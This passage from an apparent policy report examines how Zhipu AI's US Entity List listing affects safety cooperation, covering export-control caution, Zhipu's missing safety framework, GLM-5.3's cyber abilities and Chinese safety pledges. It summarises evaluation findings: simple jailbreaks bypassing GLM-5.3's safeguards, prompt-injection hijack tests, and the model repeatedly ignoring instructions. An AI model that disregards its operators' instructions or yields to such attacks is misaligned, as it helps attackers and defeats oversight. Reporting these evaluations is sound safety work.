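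An American company that found such a flaw would probably send the bare alert, and perhaps also tell its own government. A prosecutor would have little to gain from punishing someone for helping to prevent a chemical attack. But that is a guess about how officials would use their discretion, and a company's lawyer may not want to rely on it.

### Why people avoid contact that the law allows

The penalties for a mistake are high compared with what an organisation gains from most safety contacts. The website PolicyRisk lists civil penalties of about $377,700 per violation, although that figure comes from a different statute. For wilful violations, it lists a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A prison sentence over a workshop on AI risk is unlikely, but a company can avoid even a remote chance of an investigation by declining the invitation, and it loses no revenue by doing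 so.

Some institutions have put this caution in writing. The clearest case is *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*, guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory. It covers visits, guest lectures, gifts and collaboration abroad, as well as shipments of equipment, and it makes over-compliance official policy. Even if the laboratory's export control office finds that the law allows an activity with a listed organisation, the laboratory has a "general practice of declining these activities", to which senior managers may approve exceptions.

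Berkeley Lab's reasons include the risk of breaking the rules, reputational and political risk, the administrative burden of managing such relationships, and the need to protect federal research funding. To approve a visiting speaker, staff may need a CV, a passport copy, academic transcripts, details of funding and any military affiliation, and a written plan of the talk. Researchers may also have to disclose the relationship when they apply for federal grants. The laboratory suggests asking what it would risk by not engaging, but its other questions are about the risks of engaging.

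Universities can be less restrictive. Harvard's *FAQs for Program and Event Screening* (2025) generally requires no checks on who attends in-person events on the university's American campus or free online events that are open to the public without registration, provided the content isn't export-controlled. That is close to what the law requires. Staff must consult an export control administrator before they commit to a workshop at someone else's conference if the organiser doesn't provide a list of participants. Even if the subject is exempt from the regulations, they must check the organiser and sponsors against government lists.

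Harvard is more discouraging about joint research. It says staff may "Perhaps" enter into projects with listed universities, "although many such projects will be prohibited or restricted", and it requires a review before any agreement. BIS answers nearly the same question by explaining that the results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR. Both answers are defensible, but a professor who reads only Harvard's could easily conclude that a joint safety paper isn't worth proposing. The checks also apply to unfunded work, so even small projects require paperwork.

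BIS adds to this caution through its guidance. It permits purchases from a listed organisation but reminds buyers of the grounds for listing, and it treats previous employment at a listed organisation as a red flag in hiring. A young researcher in Beijing who hopes to work in the United States later therefore has a reason to avoid Zhipu's safety team, even though an American employer could legally hire them.

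There is less direct evidence on AI companies, but the June order to Anthropic is one example. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the government told the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, and that the company shut off both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. Anthropic was responding to a direct order and may have had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so its decision was not simply excessive caution. But it shows how a restriction on some people can end up affecting others when it is slow or difficult to tell them apart.

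The claim that American AI companies avoid lawful safety contact with Zhipu because of the listing is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. The companies face the same penalties as universities and laboratories, and probably more political attention. They may also have commercial reasons to avoid a Chinese competitor, which would make it hard to tell how much of any lack of contact the listing had caused. Closed meetings and joint papers are probably the most likely to be dropped. Both are usually legal, but someone has to review them first, and that person will get little credit if they go well.

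## Zhipu's safety record and foreign contacts since the listing

If American organisations avoid lawful safety contact with Zhipu, there should be some sign of it in the company's record since January 2025. Comparing Zhipu with Chinese developers outside the Entity List is more useful than comparing its own record before and after the listing. DeepSeek and Alibaba face many of the same pressures, including suspicion in Washington, without the licence requirement. The before-and-after comparison is weak because fewer than eight months passed between the Seoul summit and the listing.

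### The promised safety framework

Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework and still had not published one by the middle of 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). When the institute asked about the status of Zhipu's framework in a questionnaire for the index, the company chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

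The listing is a weak explanation for Zhipu's lack of a framework. It might excuse a delay of a few months, but not one of more than a year. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no framework either, and neither is on the Entity List. The listing may have given Zhipu less reason to produce one, but something else must explain why the other two companies had none.

Zhipu's answers suggest that it continued some safety work internally. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Zhipu was developing a plan for existential risk. In the 2026 edition, the company reported having an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI controllable. It said it hadn't published the plan because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained. It also reported having a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety,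 such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

In one answer, Zhipu said it has a written policy of notifying a regulator when a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. This is hard to reconcile with the missing framework, because the policy makes sense only if Zhipu has set thresholds, which are the core of what it promised in Seoul to publish. Either Zhipu has set thresholds and chosen not to publish them, or the policy has little content.

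Zhipu was also among the first signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, the Chinese counterpart to the Seoul text. Signatories promise, among other things, to study uncontrollable behaviour in AI agents and to share their findings publicly. In its 2025 index, the institute advised Zhipu to consider signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It gave DeepSeek and Alibaba the same advice, so Zhipu was no more reluctant to sign than these unlisted competitors.

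### The release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu became noticeably more open about severe risks in the summer of 2026. When it released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, it published benchmark results for coding but none for cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment is by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government.

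Two months later, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Zhipu would not be able to recall the weights once it released them.

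Zhipu wrote in its model card for GLM-5.3 that cyber capability had developed faster than the company expected. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from post-training, the further training developers give a base model. A developer that assessed only its base models for severe risks would have missed the change.

Zhipu also published results for GLM-5.3 on two cybersecurity tests. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

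*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Zhipu built safeguards to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese developer had previously publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

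Much of this resembles what Zhipu promised in Seoul. It assessed a severe risk before releasing the weights, took steps to reduce it, involved outsiders and told the public. But without published thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell what test result would have made it wait longer than two weeks or keep the weights private. Zhipu could argue that GLM-5.3 was not advanced enough for the commitments to apply, but that would be awkward because it had just advertised a higher CyberGym score than Mythos 5.

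GLM-5.3's safeguards seem to have been weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in the comparison, though anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test. Better safeguards would have given only limited protection, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its tendency to refuse.

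*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary restriction with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Zhipu eventually released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone use and modify them. It could not easily have required registration for an open release, and much of its appeal to foreign users comes from its openness.

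Zhipu said it published some of the missing results because of the jump in capability. That is a simpler explanation than CAISI's influence, although CAISI's July assessment had pointed out that they were missing five weeks earlier. If CAISI did influence the company, it did so by publishing its findings, which the listing doesn't restrict.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published three editions of the index since the listing. Its *AI安全指数*, a Chinese posting of the index, records that Zhipu and DeepSeek both failed in July 2025. The table gives the overall grades, along with the underlying scores out of 4.3 for the two later editions.

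| Edition | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | F | F | Not graded |
| December 2025 | D (1.12) | D (1.02) | D- (0.98) |
| July 2026 | D- (0.88) | F (0.47) | D- (0.87) |

Zhipu had the highest score of the three in both later editions, but led Alibaba by only 0.01 in July 2026. All three scores fell between those editions, and DeepSeek's fell by more than twice as much as Zhipu's. The institute had also changed some reviewers and added two indicators, one of them on military use, so small changes in score mean little. The grades provide no evidence that the listing made Zhipu less safe than comparable Chinese companies.

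Participation in the survey is more revealing than the grades. Zhipu's responses are among those the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025, and the company answered again for the next two editions. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer in December 2025. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they did not answer in 2026 either, nor did xAI or Mistral.

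So Zhipu, the listed company, has repeatedly explained its safety practices to a Western non-profit, while its unlisted Chinese competitors have not. Filling in a questionnaire is a modest form of engagement, and the listing hardly restricts it because the information goes from Zhipu to the institute. It may also be good publicity. Reviewers called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, which helps a company that wants foreign customers. Still, Zhipu would probably not have answered three times if it had given up on Western opinion after the listing.

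Zhipu's grade for risk assessment fell from D+ in December 2025 to F in July 2026. For the earlier edition, Zhipu said that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, had tested its model before release. The index praised Zhipu for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. In the 2026 survey, Zhipu said it had commissioned no independent testing before release.

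It isn't clear what changed. Both editions of the survey form listed GLM-4.6 as Zhipu's model, but some companies answered the second one about newer models. If Zhipu's two answers concern the same model, they contradict each other, perhaps because someone at the company decided that a state institute did not count as independent. If the second answer concerns a newer model, Zhipu had stopped a useful practice. The listing is an unlikely cause either way, because the tester was Chinese and faced no American restriction on working with Zhipu.

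The 2026 reviewers thought Zhipu's rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the company's own leadership. One described its reliance on government guidance about the most extreme risks as "complete passivity". The reviewers made the same criticism of DeepSeek and Alibaba. If Chinese developers generally leave severe risks to their government, that would help explain why none of the three had a framework.

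### Foreign tests of GLM models

Foreign governments have examined Zhipu's models closely since the listing. The US Commerce Department, which restricts exports to Zhipu, also tests its models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, rather than accessing the hosted model through Zhipu's API. The export rules clearly allow this kind of testing without the developer's participation.

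CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers used a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than the other Chinese models.

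Some of the assessment's results were also good for Zhipu. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was working with, and none of the publicly available attacks succeeded. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system tailored to it, although American closed models did better. CAISI published these results publicly, and a safety team at Zhipu could learn from them.

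Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar view of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, finding it the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at the time of testing. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a model Anthropic had released four months earlier.

GLM-5.3 attracted more testers. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, less than three weeks after the weights came out. It ranked the model first for cyber capability among the open-weight models it had evaluated, but about four months behind the American frontier, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a detailed report on the model's ability to write attack code, which was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

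The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's researchers ran 410 attempts at ExploitBench with GLM-5.3 and 410 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times.

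All these results came out after Zhipu released the models. American developers gave testers access earlier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that CAISI and AISI had tested early versions of GPT-5.5 before release. It had also shown AISI unpublished details of its safeguards, which helped the testers find weaknesses. Irregular, which tested GLM-5.3 after its release, did pre-release work for OpenAI and Meta. Once an open-weight model is public, testers can mainly warn people about harm that testing before release could have prevented.

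The listing doesn't seem to explain the difference, although it limits what American testers may tell Zhipu in private, because CAISI treated DeepSeek the same way and DeepSeek is not on the Entity List. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers from downloaded weights and did not use the company's API. It has also tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, another Chinese developer. The agency seems to choose Chinese models for their capabilities.

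The British and Japanese institutes offer a better test of the listing's effect, because the EAR restrict them much less. If they worked closely with DeepSeek or Moonshot before those companies released models, but avoided Zhipu, the listing would be the obvious explanation. If they worked closely with none of the three, the cause would more likely be general mistrust of Chinese developers, or the developers' own reluctance.

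### Partners, meetings and warnings

Zhipu brought in outside partners before it released GLM-5.3's weights. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names only Chinese partners: researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

The listing probably narrowed Zhipu's choice of partners by discouraging American security companies, but Zhipu had good reasons to choose Chinese ones anyway. It grew out of Tsinghua, it had little time, and it was sharing an unreleased model that could find flaws in other people's software. Few developers would give such a model to a foreign company if they could find qualified testers at home.

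The published account also suggests that the partners spent much of their effort measuring what GLM-5.3 could do. They used it to find 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 major software projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium or high severity. That is impressive evidence of capability, but it doesn't show how easily a criminal could get around the model's safeguards, which Anthropic's researchers later found inadequate.

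Closed dialogues and joint papers are harder to assess. Participants in closed meetings often agree not to publicise who attended, and a fall in joint papers could have many causes. It is unclear whether Zhipu's staff have met or co-written papers with Western safety researchers less often since January 2025. Finding out would require counting meetings and papers from before and after the listing for Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. A drop at Zhipu alone would be the strongest evidence available that the listing had reduced contact.

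Security warnings are more pressing, because in 2026 Zhipu had vulnerabilities to report, including long-hidden flaws that GLM-5.3 found in Google's Android, Microsoft's Windows and Apple's macOS. Zhipu can tell those companies about the flaws despite the listing, though the follow-up could be difficult. A Microsoft engineer may ask Zhipu how to reproduce a flaw, but sending Zhipu unpublished source code or a detailed technical explanation in reply could count as an export.

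The clearest warning to Zhipu was public. On 29 September, a month after the weights became available to download, Anthropic's researchers described the failure of GLM-5.3's safeguards. It was too late by then to fix the copies already downloaded. A private warning in mid-August might have led Zhipu to extend the two-week delay, but Anthropic would have needed access to the model in time and confidence that its lawyers would approve the message. The listing directly affects only the legal approval.

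### How Western developers see the company

In June 2025, OpenAI portrayed Zhipu mainly as a state-backed rival for government contracts, but a year later the complaints were about Zhipu's models. On 17 August 2026, three days after the GLM-5.3 launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber capabilities at or near the state of the art. Fasano and colleagues concluded that lax safeguards made GLM-5.3 a significant help to attackers, though they accepted that defenders could benefit from it too.

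These criticisms are about Zhipu's actual safety practices, which BIS never mentioned, and would apply equally to an unlisted company that released the same model. The two companies sell closed models that compete with free ones, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of open weights. But the American government's tests had already shown that GLM-5.2 would develop attacks when nobody stated a malicious purpose, so the concern isn't only commercial.

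Many Western software developers evidently disagree, since Baptista and Chen described Zhipu as gaining traction among them. Most of these developers have no compliance department to discourage them from downloading Zhipu's models, so its software has spread in countries where its safety staff may have few contacts. That seems unfortunate, because those who build on GLM models would benefit if Western testers could talk to the people at Zhipu who make them.

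### Other pressures on Zhipu

The listing is one of several constraints on Zhipu, and their timing helps separate their effects. US controls on advanced chips came before the listing. They limit the computing power Zhipu has to train and run models, and may leave less for safety testing, but they don't discourage anyone from inviting the company to a workshop. If Zhipu lost contacts after January 2025 that it had kept under the chip controls, the listing would be the more likely cause.

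Zhipu's business shows no obvious damage from either. CAISI puts its revenue at $105 million in 2025 and notes that it had doubled every year since 2022, including the year of the listing. The company went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion, and by mid-July it was worth about $65 billion. It might have grown faster with free access to American suppliers, but its prediction that the listing would not materially affect its business looks reasonable so far. The company evidently had the money for a larger safety team.

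Western developers also have their own restrictions on Chinese customers. OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024, six months before the listing. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Both policies apply whether or not a company is on the Entity List. They would keep Zhipu's researchers from running safety comparisons on the hosted American models even if BIS removed Zhipu from the list or announced that remote use was not an export.

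The American rule on remote access to advanced chips came in November 2026, so it cannot explain anything Zhipu did before then, but it could affect what the company does next. If Zhipu loses computing power that it rents abroad, it will have to decide whether to cut training, service to paying customers or safety tests first. The effect would be easy to mistake for a delayed result of the listing. Because the rule covers companies headquartered in China generally, a similar change at unlisted developers would suggest that the rule was the cause.

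China's government may soon add its own constraint. In a consultation that ran from 16 October to 15 November 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. The proposal would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities. It does not name GLM-5.3.

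According to EconoTimes, the commerce ministry would exempt technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Using a model remotely would not count as exporting it, though American law is still unclear on this point. But the controls would cover restricted technology that a company sends abroad for someone to run locally. If Zhipu's next model fell into that category, a foreign institute could test it through an API before release, but Zhipu could not freely send the institute a copy to examine on its own computers. CAISI has so far tested Zhipu's models only on its own computers.

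## Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments after the listing

Two other Chinese developers, the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments after Zhipu was added to the Entity List. The British government added them to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, 23 days after the US announced Zhipu's listing, along with the American chipmaker Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic. This increased the number of signatories from sixteen to twenty, and the number of Chinese signatories from one to three.

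The companies that joined the Seoul commitments after the listing provide the most direct evidence available on whether it deterred anyone. They joined three days before the Paris summit, when the news of Zhipu's listing was still recent. A company that had lost interest in foreign safety pledges could have chosen not to join.

MiniMax and 01.AI both had reason to follow what happened to Zhipu. According to MLex (2025), MiniMax develops multimodal language models and chatbots that play characters, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, which had also invested in Zhipu. 01.AI, founded by former Google and Microsoft executive Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models.

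### When and why they signed

Very little is known about how the two companies decided to join. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended side events at the summit, describes the organisers as unusually discreet. They updated the list on the website shortly before the summit without an announcement. MLex noticed the change that day and asked the UK technology ministry about it, but the ministry did not respond. Nvidia and Magic were added just as quietly, so the organisers were not hiding the Chinese names in particular.

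Zhipu's chief executive contributed a statement to the British announcement in 2024. Neither MiniMax nor 01.AI is known to have said publicly why it signed, when it agreed or who asked it to.

There are a few clues about when the companies decided to join. Both had signed a similar set of Chinese commitments on 24 December 2024, three weeks before the listing, so they were already willing to make safety promises of this kind. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), a Carnegie article on the Chinese commitments published on 28 January, still described further Chinese signatures in Paris as only a possibility. Singer organises unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts and might have heard of a firm decision, but he may not have known or may not have been free to say.

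Singer also reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the May 2024 summit, but he doesn't name the companies. If MiniMax and 01.AI were among them, they had been considering whether to join for more than eight months, and the listing came late in their deliberations.

Both companies may therefore have agreed before 15 January, and the British government may have taken a few weeks to update its page. That would weaken the evidence only slightly. Nobody outside knew that they intended to sign, so they could have withdrawn after the listing without embarrassment. They evidently didn't think Zhipu's treatment was a good enough reason to withdraw.

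Alternatively, they may have noticed the listing but had more to gain from signing than most Chinese companies. A developer that sells abroad can use a safety pledge to reassure customers, and an unlisted one still has American suppliers and partners to keep. This fits MiniMax reasonably well. In the newsletter article *Inside MiniMax’s Global AI Platform Experiment*, Liao treats overseas revenue as an important part of the company's business and reports that its annual recurring revenue passed $150 million in February 2026. That was a year after MiniMax signed, so it doesn't show what the company expected at the time. There is less evidence for 01.AI, apart from Lee's American career and a product that foreigners can download.

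The Seoul text also has no penalties, so a company might sign it even if the listing had made it more pessimistic about cooperation with the West. The two signatures are good evidence against a deterrent effect strong enough to keep Chinese companies from making foreign pledges at all. They don't rule out a milder effect, such as companies signing with lower expectations or putting less work into keeping their promises.

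There is also no visible sign that the listing deterred companies from joining. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek did not join in February 2025, but they had not joined in May 2024 either, before Zhipu was listed. Showing deterrence would require finding a company that had planned to sign but changed its mind after 15 January, and no company has publicly said it did so. The UK government's page shows no additions after 7 February.

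### What the two companies did next

MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the Paris deadline for publishing a safety framework. Neither met it, and METR still lists both among the signatories without a framework. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that none of the Chinese companies had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though they added that compliance was patchy worldwide.

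By METR's count, twelve of the seventeen signatories from outside China had published a framework by December 2025, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. The twelve included Nvidia and Magic, which joined on the same day.

MiniMax and 01.AI were not on the Entity List, so their inaction is further evidence that something other than the listing held Zhipu back. More likely causes are ones that apply to all three companies, such as the priorities of Chinese regulators, pressure to release models quickly, or a belief that their models were not yet at the frontier.

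MiniMax's more recent record on safety disclosure is hard to separate from that of its competitors. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including MiniMax and Zhipu but not 01.AI, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, and that only nine of those had results available by launch. The developers may have run tests privately.

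MiniMax did keep up some international contact. It is listed as a contributor to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which was co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report came out that November, nine months after MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments in the wake of Zhipu's listing. Contributors could supply text or merely comment on a draft, so MiniMax's part may have been small, but the company was willing to be publicly associated with the report.

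### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

MiniMax and 01.AI were among the 17 companies that signed the China AI Industry Alliance's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. The alliance is an industry body that works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is under the industry ministry.

Some of the Chinese text's wording is identical to Seoul's, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired it. The table compares the Chinese text that the China AI Industry Alliance published with the Seoul text in AGORA.

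| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A named leader and a specialised safety team | Internal responsibility and resources for keeping the commitments |
| Risk limits | "Realistic safety risk baselines" that each company defines | Thresholds for severe risks that would be intolerable without mitigation |
| If mitigation fails | No promise to stop | A promise not to develop or deploy the model |
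| Testing | Red-teaming before each release or update, with attention to reasoning and to uses such as healthcare, finance and law | Assessment of severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training, with outside testers |
| Security | Protection of training data, user data and infrastructure, with regular penetration tests | Protection of unreleased model weights |
| Open-source models | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific clause |
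| Transparency | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and risks | Similar information, plus a published safety framework |
| Research | Risks such as bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots | Societal risks of frontier models |

The Chinese text is stricter on everyday security than the Seoul text. Signatories have to encrypt operational data, watch for attempts to poison their training data and prepare for incidents. The Chinese text's clause on open-source models also fills a gap in the Seoul text, which matters because many Chinese developers release their weights.

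The Chinese text omits the central idea of the Seoul commitments, that a company should decide in advance what level of danger would make it stop. Its "realistic" baseline could be almost anything. The testing clause focuses on how models perform in hospitals and banks, and does not mention whether they could help someone make a weapon.

Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the Chinese government was trying to show that it welcomed AI, after its crackdown on technology companies had hurt the economy. This is his interpretation, and no signatory told him so on the record. It fits what MiniMax and 01.AI did later. When they joined the Seoul commitments, their main new promises were thresholds, a commitment to stop and a published framework, and they have not produced the framework.

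The Chinese commitments had one practical advantage over the Seoul commitments, whose text made nobody responsible for following up: CAICT did that job. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

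### Who signed at home

The seventeen signatories were Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, Tencent, Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, 360 Security, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Six of these signatories belong to groups that BIS had put on the Entity List by then: Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 360 and Fourth Paradigm. BIS added a seventh, Zhipu, three weeks later. The count is by corporate group because the legal entity that signed was not always the one BIS had listed.

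Being on the list didn't stop these six companies from making safety promises, but they made them in a domestic initiative that an institute of China's industry ministry had promoted. Singer notes that Chinese industry pledges usually follow government priorities and have sometimes foreshadowed regulation. Pledges from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A large Chinese company has good reason to sign such a document regardless of its view of the US government, so the December signatures are weak evidence of its willingness to sign a British or American pledge.

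None of the six listed groups has signed the Seoul commitments, while three of the other eleven companies have. This is weak evidence that listing deters companies from signing, because three companies drawn at random from the seventeen would all come from the eleven that were unlisted in December 2024 about 24% of the time (11/17 × 10/16 × 9/15).

The three companies that signed in Seoul or afterwards are also start-ups whose main product is a large language model, whereas Megvii and SenseTime became known for facial recognition and Huawei is a large telecommunications company. Some of the listed companies may have thought that a text about frontier general-purpose models did not apply to them. With only three signatories, one more signature or refusal would change the pattern, and no statistical test could separate the effect of a listing from that of age, size or line of business.

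### Why most Chinese companies stayed out of Seoul

Singer writes that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese companies before the summit because they had realised that the commitments would need support from China, the second great AI power. Only Zhipu signed. Singer cautions that the others were not necessarily uninterested, but he doesn't report how they replied.

His account of Chinese politics suggests one reason. Chinese institutions often launch a domestic version of an international idea, in the Communist Party's language, before they join the international one. The government announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Companies had no Chinese safety text to sign first in May 2024, but MiniMax and 01.AI had both signed the December commitments by February 2025. On this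 view, those commitments made it easier for them to join Seoul, and the listing was incidental.

That would also have been a reason to expect more than two new signatures in Paris. Fourteen other companies had signed the Chinese text but not the Seoul commitments, and none of them joined. Perhaps they thought their domestic promises were enough. The objection to red lines could also have kept them away. That objection and the other known obstacles existed before Zhipu's listing, so it is difficult to find anything that only the listing would explain.

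### Paris and the revised Chinese text

Companies had less reason to make safety promises at the Paris summit than in Seoul. Chinese participants told Geopolitechs that the emphasis had moved from safety to development and innovation. Some expected less debate about safety until scientists had better evidence that existential risks were close.

Chinese organisations still joined other foreign initiatives. The Chinese government signed the summit's final statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Baidu and Lenovo became founding members of a French-backed coalition on the environmental sustainability of AI, along with 35 other technology companies from the United States and Europe. The coalition doesn't deal with severe risks, but their membership shows that Chinese companies were still willing to join a Western-led group a month after the listing if the subject suited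 them.

Chinese delegates did complain about exclusion. According to Geopolitechs, they believed the US had tried to isolate China from AI governance, and they saw the network of AI safety institutes created under Biden as an attempt to set Western testing standards without Chinese participation. Some worried that China would feel compelled to build a rival system. The notes mention Zhipu only as an earlier signatory and don't record any complaints about its listing. The listing may have strengthened the delegates' existing grievance, but they evidently had larger examples in mind.

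Five months later, on 26 July 2025, CAICT, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state institute presented a revised version of the domestic commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The full text, reprinted by the Chinese security site secrss (2025), has a seventh commitment, on international cooperation. Under it, companies are to take part in global dialogues and share their experience of identifying, assessing and preventing risks.

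This is the opposite of what one would expect if the listing had persuaded Chinese institutions to give up on foreign contact. The revised text also asks companies to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, which brings it a little closer to the Seoul commitments. But it moves further from them by dropping the reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and it still includes no promise to stop if a model proves too dangerous.

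Elmgren and colleagues observed that DeepSeek was missing from this second round and treated its absence as significant. A reader commenting on their article disagreed, arguing that the July text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just published accounts of how they had carried out the original commitments. The launch notice partly supports the commenter, since it lists research institutions as the presenters and describes working with the companies as a next step. DeepSeek's absence in July 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it had become less willing to make safety pledges, and no evidence that Zhipu's listing was the reason.

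### The New Delhi summit

The next summit in the series, held in New Delhi in February 2026, produced another company pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. India's technology minister said leading frontier developers had made the pledge alongside Indian companies such as Sarvam and Soket, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. No Chinese company is known to have signed it.

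Companies that signed this pledge promised to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on matters such as jobs, and to evaluate models in more languages and settings. The pledge was not about severe risk, so a Chinese developer that did not sign it was not rejecting a safety commitment like those made in Seoul.

There are also simpler explanations than the Entity List. Time described China as India's strategic adversary and as all but absent from the whole summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains that, according to Fortune (2026), aims to counter Chinese AI efforts. Even if Zhipu had not been listed, few Chinese executives would have wanted to give up their holiday to attend that summit.

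### Separate pledges in 2026

Since then, companies in the two countries have mostly made commitments separately. In July 2026, Baidu and other Chinese internet companies signed a pact on how AI agents handle personal information, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, CAICT and nineteen other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a broader convention on AI agents, which is as much a plan for the industry's growth as for safety. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which range from cybersecurity and user protection to making different companies' agents work together and getting manufacturers to use them.

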